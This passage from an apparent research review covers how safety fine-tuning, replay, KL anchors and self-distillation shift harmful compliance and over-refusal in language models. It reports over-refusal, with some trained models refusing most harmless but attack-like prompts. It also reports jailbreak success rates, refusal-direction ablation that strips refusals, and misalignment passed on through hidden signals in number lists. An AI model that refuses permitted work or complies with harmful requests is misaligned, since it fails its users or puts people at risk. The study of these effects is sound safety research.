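Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the harmful score could be lower partly because the model refuses more requests of all kinds. This is a concern because the revision step trains the model to refuse the crime-novel request, which many people would consider harmless.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang measured this drawback on the same version of Llama 3 in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026). They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests and had three guard models vote on whether each answer was safe. The model gave both safe and unsafe answers to 2,388 of the requests, and only unsafe answers to five. They then trained it on the half of the 2,388 with the most unsafe answers, pairing each request with one of the model's own safe answers.

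The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the refusal rate on its harmless prompts, which only look like disguised attacks, rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. When Gupta and colleagues added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, with the model's own helpful answers, these refusal rates fell to 49.0% and 14.3%, and the attack success rate was 5.1%.

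The GR-SAP experiments also included a control model trained on its own answers to ordinary harmless prompts, a form of self-replay without safety queries. Its attack success rate was 12.8%, close to the original 11.5%, so replaying everyday conversation left harmful compliance roughly unchanged.

Training a model on its own refusals doesn't always cause so much over-refusal. When Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Their test prompts were probably easier to recognise as harmless than Gupta and colleagues' imitation attacks. GR-SAP might also cause less over-refusal, since its corrected answers make up at most 5% of the training examples, but only a test on harmless requests could confirm this.

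## Safe answers against the model's own probabilities as the replay signal

Fang and colleagues' revised self-generated answers influenced the new model through both its own text and an outside judge's standard of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated such influences. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks alongside a fixed set of replay prompts, and varied only the training signal for those prompts. In one condition, the models trained on safe answers from a public dataset. In another, they learned to reproduce the old model's own scores for each token. The remaining conditions used both signals or neither. The researchers also measured over-refusal.

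### Four conditions with one replay set

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each learned three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. The training set for each task combined 5,000 task examples with the same 500 replay examples. The training used LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights instead of changing all of them.

The replay prompts came from WildJailbreak, which supplies an answer to each prompt. The set had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests, worded like attacks, with helpful answers. The researchers ran candidate prompts through the original model. They kept a harmful request only if the model refused it, and a harmless one only if the model answered it. The replay set therefore contained no examples of harmful compliance or over-refusal.

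The training loss was

L = CE(task answers) + s · CE(supplied replay answers) + m · MSE(new logits, old logits).

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training on text. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the new and old models' logits, taken over the whole vocabulary at each position in the supplied answer. The old model scored the replay text but wrote none of it. Setting s and m to 0 or 1 gives the four conditions. Matching logits alone (s = 0, m = 1) is a version of Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020.

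The table gives percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders, so the figures for plain training differ slightly from the six-order averages given earlier. The researchers measured attack success on 240 harmful requests, and over-refusal on two test sets, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-hard.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal, easier / hard | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal, easier / hard |
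|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 / 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 / 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 / 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 / 11.1 |
| Safe answers | 1.0 | 28.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 / 77.2 |
| Logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 / 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 / 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 / 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 / 72.3 |

Training on the safe answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Logit matching prevented the damage from task training but otherwise changed little, so each model kept the fault it started with. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless prompts.

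Results were similar on three other sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, for example, Mistral's attack success rate was 35.8% originally, 66.3% after plain training, 30.3% with logit matching and 0% with safe answers.

Adding the anchor to the safe answers reversed part of their safety gain. Mistral's attack success was about six points higher than with safe answers alone, while its over-refusal was about six points lower on the hard set and eleven lower on the easier one. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, over-refusal on the hard set fell by a further 11 to 15 points across the two task orders tested, and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

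Almost none of this showed in the task scores. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions, so a developer who checked only task scores and responses to harmful requests would have missed the extra refusals.

The contrast also held across three random seeds for one task order. A single run with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 showed a difference in the same direction. Gemma started with 2.1% attack success and refused 79.0% of the hard harmless prompts. With logit matching, attack success stayed at 2.1% and refusals rose to 82.4%. With safe answers, attack success fell to 1.2% and refusals rose to 91.6%.

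### Faults that were absent from the replay set

Mistral's result is weak evidence that an anchor can preserve harmful compliance during a safety edit, because nothing in the logit-matching condition was pushing compliance down. Task training was pushing compliance up, and the anchor only had to counteract that increase.

Llama's over-refusal is a better test. Plain training reduced it from 72.4% to 11.1%, but logit matching kept it at 74.9%, even though Llama had answered every harmless prompt in the replay set. Logit matching therefore preserved an unwanted disposition that training would otherwise have mostly removed, without any written example of it. This supports the earlier guess that a disposition usually stays when the replay data doesn't show it.

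One possible reason is that logits contain information missing from the written answers. Suppose the old model refuses a request 60% of the time and otherwise begins its answer with "Sure". A saved refusal doesn't show the other 40%, so training on that text pushes the model towards always refusing. The old logits at the first position record the split, and matching them teaches the new model to reproduce it. Filtering out prompts with bad answers would not remove this signal, because the model may sometimes answer a prompt that it refused when the answer was saved.

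Another possibility is that matching tens of thousands of scores at every position leaves the model little freedom to change internal computations that it also uses on other prompts. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Repeating it with only prompts that the old model almost always refuses would help, because its logits on them would contain little sign of compliance.

In GR-SAP, replaying only Llama 3's safe answers reduced harmful compliance only slightly, perhaps because the requests were easy, in that the model already refused them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's harmful requests were easy in the same sense, yet supplied refusals to them reduced Mistral's attack success rate from 69.6% to 1.0%. Easy prompts may therefore still teach a model a lot if the answers come from outside the model, while its own refusals, like its own logits, mostly reinforce its existing behavior.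 This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differed in their tasks and in their share of harmful prompts.

### The refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked for changes inside the models. They averaged the activations of one middle layer over 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 112 harmless ones. The resulting vector is called the refusal direction because earlier work found that removing it from a model's activations can nearly eliminate refusals.

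Logit matching preserved this direction almost perfectly. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.976 (identical directions score 1). Training on safe answers reduced it to 0.718 and plain training to 0.737. These two values are nearly the same, yet one model complied with 1.0% of harmful requests and the other with 69.6%. The similarity therefore measures how much a model has changed, but not whether it has become safer.

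The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction r, scaled to length one, by replacing every activation x with x − r(r·x), and tested the models on 60 new harmful prompts. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model, 71% after logit matching and only 6% after training on safe answers. The refusals of the Llama model trained on safe answers may depend on a different direction, or on one that is easier to find in another layer. In Mistral, the figures were 42% in the original model, 32% after logit matching and 19% after training on safe answers.

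In Llama, at least, the anchor seems to have preserved both the old refusal rate and the old way of refusing, while the safe answers may have created a new way of refusing. The old tendency to comply may remain even if the model refuses in a new way. The tests used fixed, plain requests and did not include attacks designed to break the new refusals.

The study has other limits. The main models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all training used LoRA with one adapter size. The replay set always had 500 examples, the weights s and m were always 0 or 1, and automated judges scored every answer. The most important limit for safety edits is that no condition trained a model to lose one named flaw while an anchor held everything else in place. The condition with both signals came closest to this, although the formula wp/(1+w) does not apply to its squared-difference anchor.

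### Dark Experience Replay with a safer teacher

An earlier study of the same method had much better safety results because it started with a safer teacher. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) took models with no safety training and trained them on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests. They saved the logits of these safety-tuned models on a small set of refusals. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, film reviews or code, with replay equal to 5% of the task data.

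After plain training on the mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. With DER it complied with 0.5%, and its mathematics score was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after plain training. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, matching Mistral's logits left attack success at 46.7%. Matching logits preserves the teacher's behavior, so the outcome depends on whether the teacher was safety-tuned first.

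Alssum and colleagues also put harmful requests with harmful answers into the task data, so that the new examples directly opposed the anchor:

| Harmful share of the mathematics data | Attack success, plain training | Attack success, DER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 4.8 |

In the last row, 250 replay examples were enough to counteract 1,500 harmful ones. In a safety edit, the old model has the fault, so replay that preserves its behavior as strongly could prevent the correction.

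Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting was less robust. Alssum and colleagues adapted it to match the old model's final internal activations on the user's own data, with no replay set. It failed once a fifth of that data was harmful, and attack success rose to 55.6%. The researchers suggest that distillation works poorly when the new data is very different from the teacher's training data.

The model again over-refused more after DER than after plain training. With 10% harmful data in the mathematics set, it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts after DER and 1.3% after plain training. Alssum and colleagues think the additional safety data made the model more sensitive to alarming wording. But they compared DER with plain training, not the safety-tuned teacher, so DER may only have kept refusals that plain training erased, as it did with Llama 3.

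### The KL penalty in reward-based training

Developers also use the old model as an anchor in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ old).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible new model is

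new(y) = old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In their interpretation, the old model is a prior belief about which answers are good, and the reward is evidence that updates it.

Take the earlier two-option case, with misbehaviour rates of p in the old model and q in the new one, and suppose that misbehaving earns g less reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes Z:

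q/(1−q) = p/(1−p) · exp(−g/β).

The penalty therefore multiplies the old odds of misbehaviour by exp(−g/β). If p is 10%, the old odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. With g = 1 and β = 1, the new odds are 0.111 × 0.368 = 0.041, which gives a misbehaviour rate of 3.9%. With β = 0.1, the rate is about 0.0005%.

The direction of the divergence matters here too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also solved the problem with KL(old ‖ new), the divergence that self-generated replay minimises. The optimum is then new(y) = β · old(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the same 10% behaviour and a reward gap of 1, the two formulas give these rates:

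| Penalty weight β | Rate with KL(new ‖ old) | Rate with KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | effectively zero | 0.1% |

Misbehaviour falls exponentially as β shrinks with the usual penalty, but eventually falls only in proportion to β with the replay version. A developer who combined rewards with self-generated replay would therefore need a much smaller β to remove the same behaviour.

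GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³, so in theory the anchor does almost nothing to protect behaviour that the reward penalises. If two answers earn the same reward, however, g is zero and their relative odds do not change, whatever the value of β. For instance, a reward that depends only on the final number in a mathematics solution provides no incentive to remove flattery from the explanation.

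*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to safety. Let s be the probability that an answer is safe and w = exp(r/β). The new model's safety rate is the old model's average of s·w divided by its average of w. If safety and reward are independent under the old model, the average of s·w equals the average of s times the average of w, so the safety rate doesn't change.

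Cho and colleagues present this as a reason to expect reward-based training on mathematics and code to preserve safety, and they report that safety held or improved in their tests of Qwen2.5 models. But their proof also applies to unsafe models, so one that complies with 52% of harmful requests would still comply with 52% after training. If safety and reward are not independent, the change in safety equals their covariance, Cov(s, w), divided by the average of w. A reward for helpfulness that also favours harmful compliance would therefore make the model less safe.

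These formulas describe the end point of ideal training, which a real model may never reach. In the simplified model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the penalty on its own pulls the log-odds of bad answers back towards their old value at a rate proportional to β. If the reward also pushes them down at a constant rate g, the two balance when the log-odds have fallen by g/β, the same optimum as before. But with β = 0.001 that point is extremely far away, so in practice the length of training probably matters more than the anchor.

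A small β can also harm the rest of the model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a network cannot represent the ideal optimum exactly, a very small penalty will push it towards repeating a few acceptable answers, reducing the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve.

### When the old model lacks the wanted behaviour

An anchor can obstruct good behaviour that the old model rarely shows, as well as preserve bad behaviour that it often shows. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, make this argument about small models distilled from larger ones, which tend to lose rare behaviours. If developers then use the small model as the reference from which the penalty measures divergence, the reward has few chances to reinforce a wanted answer that the model seldom writes, and the penalty discourages the model from making that answer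 more likely.

The odds formula shows how large the second problem is. To raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in two, the reward must favour it by β · log(999,999), or about 13.8β. This is a severe obstacle at β = 1, but at β = 0.001 the required difference in reward is only 0.014. With weak penalties, the main difficulty is probably that the model almost never produces the behaviour.

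Cha and Cho tested whether to align a model with a reward before or after distilling it. In a toy problem, the models had to concentrate on one of eight clusters of points. The larger reference model covered six clusters, and the distilled one covered three or four. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning first generally gave higher rewards and more consistent results.

Aligning before distilling had a similar advantage with SmolLM2 language models, but that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing behaviour. Aligning first meant applying the reward to a 360-million-parameter model, while distilling first meant applying it to a 135-million-parameter one, so the larger model's capacity could explain part of the difference. The reward also favoured text that was already fairly typical of the larger model, so the experiment is a weak test of rare behaviour.

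A related problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Let Δ_new be the log-probability the new model gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one, and let Δ_old be the same difference for the old model. The size of each update is proportional to

σ(−β(Δ_new − Δ_old)),

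where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training starts with the two models equal, so this weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the new model improves on the old one.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that improving on a bad reference may not be enough. Suppose the old model gives the rejected answer about 20 times the probability of the preferred one, so that Δ_old = −3. When training has reduced this ratio to 2.7, Δ_new = −1 and the model still favours the rejected answer. With β = 1, however, the weight has already dropped to 0.12, whereas it would be 0.73 without the old model in the formula. The experiments used β = 0.1 or 0.01, where the same weakening needs differences ten or a hundred times as large. Long answers can produce such differences because log-probabilities add up over many tokens.

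In the data Yuan and colleagues examined, the reference model favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of training pairs, even when it had already learned from preferences. They replace Δ_old with zero whenever it is negative, so the anchor applies only where the old model agrees with the preference data. In a direct comparison, this raised the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. They evaluated general helpfulness, not safety, but the same change could help where an old model prefers to comply with a harmful request.

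Other methods update the reference model during training or start with a better one. *SAGE*, a method for training models to reason, reshapes the anchor where the model is uncertain, to encourage approaches the model would otherwise neglect. Yuan and colleagues' remedy depends on correct preference labels. If a label is wrong and the old model correctly ranked the other answer higher, removing the anchor makes the model being trained learn the mistake faster.

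## Self-distillation as a way to learn new skills without forgetting

Replay protects old behaviour by adding extra examples to the new ones. Self-distillation instead has the model itself supply the answers, or the target probabilities, for the new examples. These are closer to what it would have written anyway, so training should disturb the rest of the model less.

Two methods share the name Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. In the 2024 method, by Yang and others, the model rewrites the training answers once, before training starts. In the 2026 method, by Shenfeld and others, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt corrects them token by token.

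### Rewriting the training answers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked with Llama-2-7b-chat. They gave the model each instruction x together with the dataset's answer, and asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide. For mathematics problems they kept the rewritten answer only if it reached the same result, and otherwise used the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers ỹ with the ordinary loss,

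L = −log P_new(ỹ | x).

Huang and colleagues found that rewritten answers work better than real ones in replay data. Here the rewriting applies to the new task, and there is no replay.

Yang and colleagues measured safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, both as written and with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text designed to break refusals. They classified the responses by keyword. Before training, 99.8% of responses to the plain requests and 88.9% of responses to the requests with suffixes were safe. The table gives the percentages after training on six datasets.

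| Training data | Plain requests: original / rewritten answers | Attacks: original / rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 98.3 / 99.2 | 87.3 / 94.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.7 / 97.9 | 83.7 / 88.7 |
| Alpaca (mixed) | 86.5 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 86.2 |
| Dolly (mixed) | 81.7 / 96.4 | 26.5 / 72.7 |
| LIMA (mixed) | 81.4 / 94.4 | 58.1 / 78.1 |

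Rewriting helped in every comparison, though most of the models were still less safe than before training. Because the original model refused nearly all the plain requests, these comparisons mainly test whether the method preserves a good disposition. The only fault they cover is the original model's 11% failure rate under attack. With rewritten answers, that rate fell to 5.6% after the tool-use training, stayed at about 11% after the coding data and rose to between 14% and 34% after the others, so the method did not reliably preserve or remove the fault. Yang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

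### A demonstration in the teacher's prompt

The method in Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, uses one model in two roles. The student receives only the question x. The teacher receives the question and a demonstration c, which is an expert's answer to it, with a request to answer in its own words. The student writes an answer, and training reduces

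L = KL(P_new(· | x) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, c)).

At each token of the student's answer, this moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The training is on-policy because the current student generates the text. In practice, using the reverse direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), at each token of the student's text worked better. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The student learned less from a teacher frozen at the start, and training was unstable when the teacher always had the student's latest weights.

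The method needs a teacher that is more capable than the student but similar to it. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the demonstrations in its prompt. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in the ordinary way.

The next table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average of six general benchmarks. Re-invocation is a repair step after ordinary fine-tuning. In this step, the model learns from its original version on general prompts, so the method closely resembles self-generated replay.

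| Training | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| With re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train a single model on the three tasks in turn, the model kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on a task dropped as soon as training moved to another.

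The experiments measured only benchmark scores. The benchmark closest to a test of disposition is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The original model scored 47.9. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to between 36.8 and 39.8, while self-distillation left it between 46.5 and 47.3, so self-distillation largely preserved the model's truthfulness but did not improve it.

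Self-distillation did create one small bad habit. Some students copied openings such as "Based on the text..." from teachers that had been given a text in their prompts, even though the students' own prompts contained none. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped this.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the demonstration with feedback. In their method, SDPO, the model attempts a programming problem and receives an error message or one of its own successful solutions. With this feedback f in its prompt, the same model then scores every token of the original attempt y. The loss is

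L = Σ_t KL(P_new(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, f, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the attempt up to token t. They compared SDPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several attempts at the same question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | New coding task | Following instructions | Hard user prompts | Creative writing | General knowledge | Average of the four old tests |
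|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, but the methods' averages on the old tests differ by only one point, and even SDPO lost about a fifth of its creative-writing score. These benchmarks also don't measure harmful compliance, flattery or over-refusal.

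### Why on-policy training might forget less

The usual explanation comes from two 2025 papers. According to *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), *RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model and that this divergence predicts forgetting, while *Retaining by Doing* attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. When a model trains on its own answers, it mostly adjusts how often it writes things it could already write. Training on text from other sources can force it to give high probability to wording it would almost never have used.

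Suppose the old model succeeds at a task with probability s and the new one must succeed with probability a. The closest solution, meaning the distribution with the smallest KL(new ‖ old), multiplies the probability of every successful answer by a/s and of every unsuccessful one by (1−a)/(1−s). For example, going from 40% to 70% success multiplies the probability of each successful answer by 1.75 and halves that of each unsuccessful one. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same.

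Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse forgetting with a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1−β. If the two don't overlap, ordinary fine-tuning on new examples has the loss

log(1/(1−β)) + a term that does not depend on β.

This is smallest at β = 0, so training eliminates the old behaviour even if the model represents it perfectly. Mixing in a share λ of old examples moves the minimum to β = λ, as in the earlier calculation for replay.

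On-policy training that minimises KL(new ‖ target) has its optimum at β = α, where β is the old behaviour's share in the new model and α is its share in the target. The old behaviour survives because the target includes it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan treat this as the ideal outcome of continual learning, but in a safety edit the developer may want to remove the old behaviour.

### Why closeness preserves good and bad behaviour alike

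KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so reducing a behaviour's probability from 10% to 1% adds the same amount to the divergence whether the behaviour is refusing to help with a crime or agreeing to help.

A disposition that is independent of success keeps its old rate, as in Cho and colleagues' result for reward-based training. Suppose instead that a model flatters the user in 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If training raises its accuracy from 40% to 70% while keeping it as close as possible to the original model, the overall rate of flattery falls from 32% to 26%, but only because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

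On prompts unrelated to the new task, the solution closest to the original model is no change, so a flawed model would keep its flaws, much as Mistral and Llama did with logit matching.

### What a demonstration can change

A teacher with a demonstration in its prompt isn't just a copy of the old model, however. Shenfeld and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

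r(y) = log P(y | x, c) − log P(y | x).

An answer gets a negative reward if the demonstration makes it less likely, and zero if the demonstration doesn't affect its probability. Training can therefore change the disposition if the demonstration affects the probability of answers that show it.

In the two-option case, suppose the teacher misbehaves at rate t when it sees the demonstration. If the teacher is frozen, the loss is smallest when the student also misbehaves at rate t, whichever direction of the divergence the developer uses. If a demonstrated refusal divided Mistral's odds of complying by 20, self-distillation would train Mistral towards a harmful compliance rate of 5%, down from 52%, compared with 26% for replay with equal weights.

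A moving teacher, which is remade from the student as it learns, can lower the rate further. Once the student has reached 5%, a new teacher made from it would have odds 20 times lower, which is a rate of about 0.3%, provided the demonstration still had the same effect. Repeated rounds can also increase compliance. If something in the prompt doubled the odds of compliance each time, a model that started at 1% would reach 56% after seven rounds. Repeated self-distillation with a cue has made safe models comply with harmful requests.

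Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations about tools, science, medicine and news, so their experiments do not test a safety edit. Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe provides closer evidence. An instruction to refuse did change the disposition, but the model generated the training text with that instruction in its prompt, and a guard model filtered the text.

There is also evidence that a demonstration can accidentally change a general habit. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher's prompt included the full solution to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

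The extra information seems to have caused the harm. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 37.2%. Learning from a larger teacher that didn't see the solutions raised this to 39.2%, but learning from the same teacher with the solutions reduced it to 35.0%. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the whole solution.

Teachers that had the solution gave low probability to words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. In one answer that reached the right result, the teacher's probability for "but" was about 330,000 times lower than the student's. The teacher has little need to reconsider because it already has the solution, but the student will have to work without the solution. After training, the five models used words associated with checking, such as "verify", 1.35 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 1.63.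 Kaur and colleagues do not claim that this caused the lower accuracy.

Checking one's work is a desirable disposition, and nobody had set out to remove it. Kaur and colleagues did not measure any unwanted disposition. Their result also doesn't hold for every task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its answers became only 9% shorter. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, the harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed to write very long answers.

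### Replacing an old behaviour

Learning a new tool doesn't necessarily conflict with anything the model already does, but a safety edit has to replace an existing response. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks with such a conflict. In one, the compass directions were rotated by 90 degrees. In the other, all numbers were in base nine, so that (153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8))) equals 3 instead of 4. The prompts did not mention either rule, so the model had to give up its usual interpretation of directions and numbers.

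A study of 1,200 runs with two models compared training on the student's text with training on text from the teacher, which had the reference answer in its prompt. Teacher-written text raised the accuracy gain by a median of 8 percentage points on the conflicting tasks but made little difference on the ordinary tasks. Performance on five general benchmarks differed by less than a point either way.

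Zuin and colleagues explain that the student's own answers stay close to its old behaviour and seldom reach the points where the new behaviour is needed. For example, a model that begins almost every reply to a harmful request with "Sure" will rarely write the middle of a refusal, so the teacher has little chance to correct it there. In their small simulated model, the advantage of teacher-written text generally grew as the old behaviour became more confident. If safety edits work the same way, on-policy training will be least effective against the most established dispositions.

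Ordinary fine-tuning still produced the largest gains on most tasks, but in those cases it lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 3 to 21 points. The study did not test harmful compliance or other unwanted dispositions, so the conflicting tasks are only an analogy for a safety edit.

High retention can also mean that the model has learned very little. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) taught three models facts from recent news. With Shenfeld and colleagues' method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 5.75% of the test questions correctly, and its average on general benchmarks barely changed, from 65.98 to 65.14. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.25% on the news questions but reduced the general average to 60.48. The method had done much better in Shenfeld and colleagues' own test on recent disasters, where 89% of answers were fully correct.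 This may be partly because their teacher's prompt contained the source article as well as the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also added an anchor to ordinary fine-tuning, λ · KL(old ‖ new), computed on the same tokens as the new facts. At λ = 0.1 the model learned about as well as without the anchor, but at 0.3 and above it learned much less. By the earlier formula, a token that the old model gave almost no probability should still reach 1/1.3, or 77%, at λ = 0.3, enough to make it the most probable choice. Training evidently fell short of that optimum, at least on unseen test questions. An anchor might therefore obstruct a safety edit more than the formula implies, but Zhu and colleagues measured performance only on the new tasks and general benchmarks.

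### Drift over a series of tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO. After the mathematics stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the series, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. A version with a fast-moving teacher collapsed during the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

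Their explanation is that on-policy text does not guarantee a small divergence. GRPO rewards any successful answer, while a self-distillation teacher also favours a particular way of getting there, including its phrasing and format. Let B be the distribution that results from following the teacher at every token, and Q the closest distribution to the old model with the same success rate. Then

KL(B ‖ old) − KL(Q ‖ old) = KL(B ‖ Q) ≥ 0.

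The right-hand side is the extra drift caused by the teacher preferring some answers over others that are equally successful or equally unsuccessful. In the mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps avoided much of the damage caused by a teacher that changed quickly.

Extra drift might weaken an unwanted disposition as well as a skill, but nothing in the loss directs it towards the disposition. A model could lose most of its ability to use tools and still flatter its users. Wang and colleagues scored only benchmarks, so their results don't show whether dispositions weakened too.

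## Traits passed on through unrelated model outputs

Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' students copied a habitual opening phrase from their teachers, which a text filter could have caught. A student can also acquire a trait that its training text doesn't show. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The effect matters for replay because a developer may try to make a flawed model's outputs safe by removing the samples that look bad.

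### Owls and number sequences

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's number lists often picks up the teacher's favorite animal, and that code and written-out reasoning can pass on the preference too. In the main experiment, the teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The researchers ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of these lists without the system prompt. To test for the preference, they ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

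Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned owls in 1.1% of its answers before training and in 30.7% after training on numbers from an owl-loving copy of itself. The rate rose from 0.6% to 48.1% for whales, but only from 1.7% to 6.5% for cats. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points for owls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked up the preference for owls but none of the other four tested.

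A system prompt also made the teacher malicious. After training on the teacher's number lists, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of a set of open-ended questions, up from none. The Llama student's rate stayed below 1%. In the original study, according to Nature Asia, students inherited misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect is usually much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models, each of which generated 40,000 number lists. To make transfer more likely, they scored the lists with each student model before training, then trained it on the 10,000 it associated most strongly with the trait. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait after training.

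| Teacher and student | Owl preference | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both Qwen | 10.4 | 45.2 |
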